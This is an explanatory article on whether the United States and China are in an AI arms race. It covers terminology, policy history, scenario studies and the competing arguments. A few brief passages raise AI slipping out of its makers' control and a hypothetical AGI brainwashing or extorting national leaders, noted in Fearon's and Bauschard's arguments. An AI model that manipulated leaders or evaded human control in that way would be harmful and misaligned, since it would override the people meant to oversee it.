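# Multipolar AI development between the United States and China: the arms-race scenario and how likely it is

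## What a multipolar AI race would be

A multipolar AI race is a possible future in which several developers of advanced AI, most of them American or Chinese, stay close in capability and push one another to move faster. Public and private money and mistrust between Washington and Beijing would drive it. American politicians often speak as though the race has already begun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that this is far from clear, and that the disagreement is partly over terminology.

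### The terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The definition is relative, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary by the end of 2026. Some writers on regulation define the term by danger instead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses it for models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety.

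A *pole* is a state or company able to build frontier AI without depending on a rival. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, the British politician Tom Tugendhat sets a similar standard for what he calls sovereignty. He argues that a country must be able to design, train, run and secure foundational systems itself, and that access to somebody else's tools does not count. Chinese developers meet this standard only in part if they train on American chips or rely on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its ability. American companies depend on Taiwan for many of their best chips, but this does not disqualify them as poles because Taiwan is not a rival.

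A *multipolar* world has several poles of comparable strength, and a *bipolar* world has exactly two. Which term fits AI development depends on whether one counts states or companies. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts states and calls the AI world "currently bipolar", with Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf states hoping to change that. Counting companies gives half a dozen or more serious developers. Both counts are useful because a government can regulate competition among its own companies, but no higher authority can regulate competition between two states.

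*Parity* is a gap small enough that either developer could plausibly take the lead. An *arms race*, in the broad sense, is a contest in which each side speeds up its build-up because the other does, out of fear of falling behind. Fast build-up on both sides is not an arms race unless each is reacting to the other.

### From the 2017 plan to December 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan that described AI as a new focus of international competition (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The Council acknowledged weaknesses, including in high-end chips, and wanted laws, ethical norms and ways to assess AI safety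 in place by 2025. One can read the plan as the opening of a race, but also as industrial policy, since so much of it concerns factories, hospitals, farms and cities.

Two years later, presidential candidate Andrew Yang warned in a debate that the United States was potentially losing an AI arms race to China, Foreign Policy (2019) reported. In October 2022, the US government introduced its first broad export controls on advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, limiting what companies could sell to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and investors and governments began to treat general-purpose AI as something worth competing for.

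In late 2024 an official commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning system of the time. Many Americans had assumed that US chip export controls would keep China much further behind. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it.

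American policy since then has been inconsistent. President Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, but his administration let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, ship its H200 processors to China under certain conditions. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, describes repeated reversals on the chip trade. A government that put the race above everything else would be unlikely to let its rival buy the equipment, which is one reason to doubt that Washington's actions have matched its rhetoric.

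In December 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lead on the American side. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) also places Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, among the leaders, and Meta is spending to compete. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, while Huawei makes both models and the chips to run them. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by some months.

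### The quarrel over "arms race"

The defence analyst Paul Scharre made the best-known case against the phrase "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scharre begins by arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. It is closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and its civilian uses may matter more to national power than its military ones.

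Scharre then applies a test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, an arms race requires two or more nations with roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign policies. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and because of the rivalry rather than domestic politics. By Wallace's figures, military spending normally grew 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as 25. Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about the rivals, but their spending does not meet the test. Bloomberg Government estimated that American defence research on AI was $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition".

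This is less conclusive than it seems, because Wallace's test measures military budgets and the money in frontier AI is overwhelmingly private. Scharre anticipates the objection and replies that private investment mostly does not go into weapons, so adding it would only weaken the case for the word "arms". That is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether the build-up of frontier AI has the other property Wallace cared about, that each side grows because its rival does. The evidence on this is less clear. The Bennett School essay gives a plausible explanation for why the metaphor persists, which is that the leading companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share and people project that fight onto nations. If OpenAI builds a data centre out of fear of Google, the spending is competitive and may be abnormal, but it has little to do with China.

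Most scholars distinguish AI competition as a whole from its military applications. In a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for the whole competition because the technology is so general, but accept that a wider technology race could include a military arms race. Eslami, Vieira and colleagues use "arms races" in roughly this military sense in *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, which covers command systems and military doctrine. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) would replace the arms-race metaphor with "geopolitical innovation race".

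The competition is dangerous whatever it is called. Scharre himself sees a *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. He also worries that the mere perception of a race could lead armed forces to skip testing. The existing rivalry between the United States and China gives some further reason for concern. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites research in which arms races within an existing rivalry were associated with a markedly higher probability of war, though the same work cautions that arms races do not reliably cause wars.

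The word "race" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people are hurrying or that their situation rewards hurrying, and Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the first is no evidence of the second. She gives the example of cities competing to drag wooden horses through their own gates. The cities are racing, but whether they should be depends on what is inside the horses.

### How spending could turn into a race

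In the arms-race scenario, governments and investors spend heavily on frontier AI, and several developers across both countries stay near parity. Each side sees the other's progress as a threat, so it speeds up and takes less care, which gives its rival a new reason for alarm and more spending. Any of these steps could fail to happen.

Spending could dry up if progress stalled, electricity ran short, or investors stopped expecting to earn their money back. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that private investors hold back when rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, because they see little return they can defend.

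Parity could end if one developer pulled away, most dramatically if its AI began improving itself faster than others could follow. Export controls might end it more slowly by limiting Chinese companies' access to compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI). Rivals stay level mostly by copying, whether through distillation, espionage or leaked model parameters, but easy copying also reduces the profits that fund the next round of development. A long race therefore requires copying to be easy enough that no developer pulls away and, unless governments fund development for security reasons, hard enough that leading is still profitable.

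A rival's progress becomes a threat when a government believes that the first state to reach AGI would hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to this belief. It proposes resilience as the remedy, because a country that expects to ride out a rival's breakthrough has less cause to panic. Better information would also help, but it is hard to get. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, Haydn Belfield and his co-author draw on the nuclear competition to warn that fears of an adversary's capabilities can be overblown, and that a state acting on them may launch a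 build-up that does not suit its real situation.

A race leaves less time to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and it draws people and money away from safety research. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. A race adds political pressure against regulation too. When he announced a 2025 Senate hearing, Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to adopt European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats such statements as a central American argument for light regulation.

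Scharre uses the V-22 Osprey aircraft as an example of how deadlines can affect testing. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 American servicemembers. The case shows that an organisation with strong reasons to test can still skip tests when a deadline is near, though it proves nothing about AI companies.

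More safety work would not necessarily fix this. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investment can raise the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the same model, the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. Common rules could prevent this, since no competitor would then fall behind by being careful. Financial regulators do something similar when they halt trading after sharp price swings. The United States and China have no common regulator, so they would have to agree on the rules and find ways to check on each other.

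### RAND's other futures

Multipolar racing is only one possible future. In *AI and Geopolitics*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) describe four futures that differ in who controls AI development. In one, American companies lead with little interference from their government. In another, Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough that surprises the world. In the most cooperative, governments, companies and universities in many countries pool computing resources in a consortium and test systems together.

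In the remaining future, the US government, alarmed by the speed of progress, uses nationalisation and regulation to gain a monopoly over data centres, computing resources, advanced algorithms and talent. It shares this monopoly with select partners such as the United Kingdom. This would end the race inside the United States but might start one abroad, as Pavel and colleagues thought other governments could launch their own programmes for fear of being left behind. The experts they consulted also considered China highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, but that was more than a year before DeepSeek released R1.

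*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, assumes that AGI is possible and would transform the world. Its eight scenarios vary by how centralised development is and whom it empowers. The closest in premise to a multipolar race is "Cold War 2", in which several actors develop AGI and America's adversaries gain from it. Centralised development favours the United States in "The New '90s" and China in "Authoritarian Advantage", and weakens both in "The AGI Coup". Development stops altogether in "The Corked Bottle" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing". The RAND team interviewed 26 people and chose its scenarios for the size of their effects, so inclusion is not evidence that a scenario is likely.

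### Three questions that divide the views

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems in government, published their essay in *Foreign Affairs* on 27 January 2026. They think most confident advice about AI strategy rests on unstated answers to three questions. Will progress accelerate toward superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work), or plateau for an extended period? Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or spending its resources elsewhere because it expects to be able to imitate later? Combining the two possible answers to each question gives eight possible worlds.

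| Progress | Copying | China | The world that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the frontier |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
| Plateau | Hard | Racing | A grinding race to innovate |
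| Plateau | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Plateau | Easy | Racing | A race to spread systems abroad |
| Plateau | Easy | Not racing | A technology like earlier ones, as with 5G |

The United States and China are in a race in any scenario where China is racing, but the stakes depend heavily on how far AI progresses. If progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive. If it plateaus, the two countries would be competing for something closer to market share and influence abroad. Whether AI reaches superintelligence, how hard it is to catch up, and whether China races also affect one another. Tighter export controls would make catching up harder, and Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States did reach superintelligence, China would probably start racing overnight. So even if China is not racing today, that is weak evidence about what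 it would do after a breakthrough.

People who believe the United States must win the race generally expect that progress will be rapid, that AI will be hard to copy and that China is going all out. Others think Chinese policy shows more interest in putting existing AI to use, which weakens the case for an emergency effort. Those who expect many developers to reach the frontier assume that copying is easy. The view that both sides would lose a race fits the grid less well. People who hold it often agree that progress could be very fast, but they object that nobody may be able to control the result, which none of the three questions covers. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding a question about this later, as a choice between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence, if superintelligence comes within reach.

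## The view that the race is real and must be won

People who want the United States to win the AI race argue that frontier AI will bring economic and military power to whoever leads in it, and that a lead could grow once AI does much of AI research. They expect China to keep building no matter what Washington does, so they think unilateral American restraint would only change who comes first. They also argue that a secure lead would give the leader time to make its systems safe, which is why some of the best-known advocates of this view can hold it while being frightened of AI.

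### Who makes the case

The idea reached American policy before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared for China's progress and asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links the policy of those years to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

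Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for that belief in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He thought that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that millions of copies of it could then do a decade's worth of research on algorithms in a year or less. A country with the resulting superintelligence might outclass its rivals' armed forces as badly as the American-led coalition outclassed Iraq's in 1991. Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety reasons, because a leader ahead by a year or two, rather than a month or two, could slow down at the most dangerous moment to work on alignment. He expected the US government to take charge of development by 2027 or 2028, but as of late 2026 private companies still run it.

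The Trump administration makes a more conventional case. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets the world's standards and reaps the economic and military benefits. The plan proposes lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American chips and models to friendly countries. It also endorses open-weight models, which fits a goal of winning market share better than one of guarding a technical lead. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it could still hold if AI progress plateaued, while Aschenbrenner's would fail.

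The fullest recent statement of this view is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), in which the company imagines two versions of that year. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead because Washington has tightened export controls and curbed distillation by Chinese companies. In the second, Washington has done neither, and Chinese developers are a few months behind and winning customers with cheap systems that are good enough. Anthropic competes with those developers and would profit from the policies it recommends. In *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, Murrell (2025) made the same point about an earlier essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the evidence closely, though it does not refute the argument.

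Segal is more guarded. He reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance, measured by clusters of specialised chips, and China had 15 per cent. He thinks Europe, India and other middle powers may never catch up if development keeps needing enormous resources and AI begins to improve itself, but he does not apply this to China. He expects the United States to keep its lead if the government works well with its AI companies, but he worries that the government will not do so. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal counts the Chinese government's steadier relationship with its companies as an advantage.

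### How AI would turn into power

Researchers at OpenAI argue from history that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer began as an aid to commercial navigation. It also let navies work out their longitude, and European fleets could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them.

Anthropic describes several ways AI could increase a government's power. AI could speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in models would spread to other technologies. A government could also deploy a new military capability within weeks, because it arrives as software. Rulers who now depend on large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression might no longer need them.

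Anthropic's best evidence is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. The company gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the makers of Firefox then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This is a real example of a short lead mattering, but such an advantage can shrink because later attackers cannot use the bugs that defenders have already fixed.

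A country could lead in AI models and still lose power. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how either the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI approaches. The simplest version of the case for winning leaves out the possibility of loss, but Anthropic's version includes it. Anthropic describes four fronts: having the best models, which it considers the most important, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster, and a country whose politics broke down under mass job losses might gain little from having the best ones.

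*Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from Georgetown University's CSET, similarly argues that winning the race guarantees no economic or military benefit unless the winner has a "theory of victory", meaning a worked-out path from better AI to some outcome it wants. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* holds that AGI could produce strategic surprise only if armed forces integrate its applications. Armies and ministries usually take years to reorganise around a new tool, so a lead of a few months could end before either side had made much use of the technology.

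### Would AGI upset the military balance?

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War has an obvious gap, because China has nuclear weapons and Iraq did not. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views on how much this matters.

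The political scientist James Fearon argues that reaching AGI first would not bring the sudden jump in military advantage that people use to justify an all-out race. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to get an enormous number of things right in a single attempt that nobody can rehearse. Even without AGI, the defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, and choose its moves at random so that no intelligence could predict them. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. In Fearon's view, a state that can still destroy a few cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the invader's drones are.

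He admits that some hypothetical abilities would defeat these measures, such as an AGI's ability to brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anybody's main worry. His argument also covers only conquest and other threats to a state's vital interests. If he is right, a country with better AI could still grow much richer, win conventional wars against states without nuclear weapons, or damage a rival through cyberattacks, but winning the race would not let it simply dictate terms to China.

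Even so, Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could lead a rival to attack first, whether or not such a strike is technically possible. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, shares that concern. He notes that the Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, whereas AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. This is a problem for anyone seeking a decisive lead, because the more credible the lead looks, the more reason the other side has to act before it arrives.

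Sarah Kreps comes closest to defending speed. She argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have, so getting through it faster may be safer. Her argument assumes that governments can observe one another's progress, for instance through published evaluations and the amount of compute in use. She also wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon. Her case for moving quickly could support trying to win the race, but these conditions do not. She and Brundage are also discussing different technologies. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

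### From a lead of months to a lasting one

If nuclear weapons rule out a quick victory, the case for winning depends more on the lead lasting. Amodei's early-2025 essay, as quoted by Murrell, held that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems would help to build their successors. Anthropic has since described the process in more detail. A company with more compute can run more experiments, so it finds more improvements to its algorithms, and each improvement gets more out of the same chips. Once AI models do the research themselves, extra compute also means extra researchers, which speeds up the cycle. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, said that this had begun and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

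The argument depends on how fast AI progresses and how long the fast progress lasts. Suppose that a Chinese developer follows the same path as an American one, six months later. If capability, on some scale, doubles every six months, the American system is always twice as capable. If AI research by AI cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month delay produces a 64-fold difference. The gap in capability can therefore become much larger even if the lead stays at six months. But the gap lasts only as long as the fast progress does, because if the leader hits a plateau, the follower reaches it six months later.

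A short lead therefore becomes a lasting advantage only under further conditions. The leader might move through each stage faster than the follower, most likely because it has more compute, or it might do something its rival cannot undo while it is far ahead. Advocates say little about what that would be. Military domination is one possibility, but Fearon's objections apply to it. Anthropic imagines a gentler cycle, in which the leader attracts allies, customers and talent, and these in turn strengthen its lead. Such advantages are valuable, but countries have often lost them. Anthropic says there is no finish line and expects an "ongoing contest for advantage", which is a much weaker claim than that the leader will dominate permanently.

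Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions this step, asking how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is not clear why the United States would still control it. This is a good objection, because the compounding argument is strongest when AI is improving itself very quickly, which is also when its makers have the least time to check what they have built.

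The record so far gives little support to the argument that leads compound, but doesn't rule it out. In May 2026, after years of export controls and with a large American advantage in compute, Anthropic cited estimates that put American models "at least several months ahead" and wrote that Chinese developers were "not far behind". If leads had compounded strongly before then, Chinese developers would probably have fallen well behind. Advocates can reply that AI has only recently begun to do much AI research, and that Chinese developers kept up by taking shortcuts.

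### Leaks, and the compute that cannot leak

The most common objection to the compounding argument is that rivals can use those shortcuts to catch up with the leader. A model is a file, and anyone who steals it has the result of all the research that went into it. Brundage writes that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers, and cites RAND researchers who thought the companies were years away from it. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that American companies guarded their secrets so badly that their lead could vanish overnight. Distillation does not require a break-in. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts for it and get near-frontier performance at a fraction of the cost.

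Supporters of this view reply that nobody can copy compute. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States, but he too thinks that computing power will be the main limit on adapting and running whatever they steal. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both countries had the same model, the American side could then use 11 times as many copies of it to do AI research. It would not make progress 11 times as fast, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others, but it would probably soon have a better model.

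This is the best argument from those who say the race must be won, but it applies better to some uses of AI than to others. Running an economy or an automated research programme on AI takes vast numbers of copies. A cyberattack may need only a few, so a stolen or distilled model could be nearly as dangerous in the hands of an attacker with less compute. Companies can also get around limits on compute by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies do both, and its forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead depends on Washington stopping them. The United States might therefore achieve a durable lead through policy, but being ahead today does not guarantee one.

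### Why a rival would not stop

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Even Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

Chinese official texts support the claim that Beijing intends to compete. The State Council's 2017 plan opens with the aim of building a first-mover advantage in AI, and in 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was an important means of winning the initiative in global technological competition. Strategists in the People's Liberation Army, as Anthropic describes them, see the "intelligentization" of their forces as a way to catch up with and then surpass the American military. But none of this shows that Beijing shares Aschenbrenner's belief that the first to AGI will rule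 the world. "First-mover advantage" is a stock phrase of industrial policy, and a government can want to be first in an industry without holding that belief. It is disputed whether Beijing is racing for AGI at all.

The events of September 2026 are better evidence that neither government would slow down alone. After Amodei called for slower development, Chinese state media described the proposal as an American strategy of containment, while Trump called it a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Advocates of winning see this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. But two governments that would gladly slow down together might respond the same way if they did not trust each other, so the episode is much weaker evidence about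 whether they would accept a joint slowdown that each could check.

### What the lead is for

Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would relieve the pressure that a close race puts on testing and regulation, and would give Washington more influence over safety in China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He did not think so in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

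Ordinary safety precautions would reduce the American lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If that is roughly right, the fear of losing to China is a poor reason to oppose testing requirements. Slowing development for a year or more would reduce the lead much more.

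A national lead also does not necessarily give any company time to spare. If OpenAI is a year ahead of every Chinese developer but only a month ahead of Google, it still has to hurry. This is why Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, though some of these agreements would need government help to be legal. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI division backed a coordinated slowdown. Trump and his adviser David Sacks responded by defending minimal regulation, and Trump said that critics were raising "things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). The White House has since moved somewhat towards Amodei's position. He reports that its Accord on Super Intelligence favours placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

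Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead, but Trump treats the lead as the goal, while Amodei wants to use some of it to slow development. Amodei believes that coordinated pacing could provide more time without giving up the American lead. With a lead of several months, the United States could delay for a year or two and stay ahead only if export controls first made the lead much longer, or if China slowed down as well.

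## The view that the two countries are not running the same race

The case for winning the race assumes that China's leaders want to reach superintelligence first. Some scholars, journalists and China analysts doubt this. They think that American companies are racing one another to AGI while the Chinese government mainly wants to use AI in its economy. If they are right, China's sprint for superintelligence exists largely in American accounts of it, though those accounts could still provoke a real race.

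### An American story about China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in a book chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the United States and China are not running the same race. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that the two countries compete in AI but rejects the stronger claim that Beijing, too, believes the first to superintelligence will dominate for good.

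In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and regarded current methods as a promising step that probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and thought the race to AGI was between American companies.

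The journalist Garrison Lovely came to a similar view by examining a congressional commission's 2024 report, which called for an AGI Manhattan Project. In "China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race", he argued that the commission offered no substantive evidence that China was racing to AGI, and that its technical mistakes suggested it had little expertise in AI. The Chinese plans he looked at were about industrial growth and regulation. The subtitle of his 2026 book *Obsolete*, discussed in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), describes the race as the AI industry's own.

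In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (*The Cairo Review*, 2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the idea of an arms race to researchers who saw control of computing hardware as a way to stop anybody from misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China. It then merged with a belief in Washington that the United States could hold rivals back at technological "choke points", which led to the export controls of October 2022. Unlike Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, Triolo thought by mid-2025 that the idea, though wrong at first, had begun to look like a self-fulfilling prophecy.

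### Who gains from the story

Companies have used the race to ask for money and lighter rules, as Yi-Ling Liu shows with several examples in Transformer. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for data centres, government contracts and looser copyright rules.

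Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to older cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. They draw on the political scientist Jack Snyder, who argues in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that great powers so often adopt aggressive policies that harm them because a few groups, such as armed services and heavy industry, collect most of the gains while everyone shares the losses. Those groups have more reason to organise, and they often know more about the threat than anyone who might contradict them. They also trade support with one another, so a country can end up with a more aggressive policy than any single group wanted.

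AI companies fit only part of this theory. They know far more than officials do about what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of what the Politburo wants. Their interests also conflict. Anthropic cites the race as a reason to restrict chip sales to China, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to allow them. Lobbyists can use the idea of a race to support opposite policies, but that doesn't make the idea false.

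The critics' sources are also less independent than they look. Liu's article is largely based on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both of them. What Chinese companies and officials are doing is better evidence of China's aims.

### The races China is running

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China was running several AI races at once, over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. In the Brookings podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they expect AI to transform their economy but don't organise their efforts around AGI.

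Chinese developers are racing to get more out of each chip mostly because they have fewer and weaker chips and much less money than American developers. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text. Chinese developers also compress models by storing each parameter less precisely, in as little as four bits. American companies use these methods too, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research "largely out of necessity".

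The preference for open-weight models is partly a choice. Giving a model away suits a company that is short of chips, because users run it on their own computers. It also wins customers and goodwill abroad, which Beijing values. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026). *Two Loops* describes a Chinese strategy of spreading open models and collecting data from factories and robots. This is much closer to Chan's account than to the earlier one from USCC, which had asked for a Manhattan Project.

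China's focus on adoption looks like a real choice, because it came before the chip shortage. Its "Internet Plus" policy of 2015 and its AI plan of 2017 already aimed to spread digital technology through the economy, years before the 2022 export controls. An essay in American Affairs warns against assuming that China has merely settled for less than the frontier. But China is not clearly winning at adoption either. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* puts the share of Chinese organisations using cloud services at about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, calls this sort of lag a "diffusion deficit".

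Robotics is the clearest case of China using its existing strengths. China has the largest manufacturing industry in the world and makes most of the parts a robot needs. Unitree, a Chinese company, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are trying humanoids on their assembly lines. Chan expects the robots in use to generate data for training better ones. Chip controls may have made robotics more attractive to China, but it would have had good reasons to pursue robotics anyway.

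The two countries can still be rivals. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Chan himself describes an AI race between them "over global power and influence". This is consistent with his other work if the race is for influence rather than AGI, but it shows how easily people can shift between the two meanings of "race". His fellow panellist David Edelman, a former White House official, also complicates the idea that the race is an American invention. He thinks American leaders often use it to justify policies they already favour, whereas in China it is "more baked into the dynamic".

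### "AI+" and the Five-Year Plan

The main Chinese policy on adoption is "AI+", which the State Council set out in detail in August 2025. Its guidelines cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They aim for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. According to Liu, they never mention AGI or superintelligence. This omission is weaker evidence than it may seem that China isn't pursuing either, because a policy about adoption probably wouldn't mention a separate research programme, let alone a secret one.

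The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China released in March 2026, is more informative because it covers the whole economy. The plan mentions AGI only mildly, promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls on semiconductors. The difference in wording suggests that Chinese planners consider chips more urgent than AGI. The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean something less dramatic than Altman does.

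Liu adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project would need. The Five-Year Plan directs officials to coordinate where data centres are built, but DigiChina's contributors read this as an attempt to stop local governments wasting money on unneeded facilities. Coordinating locations is very different from pooling compute for one enormous training run, though it would make pooling easier later.

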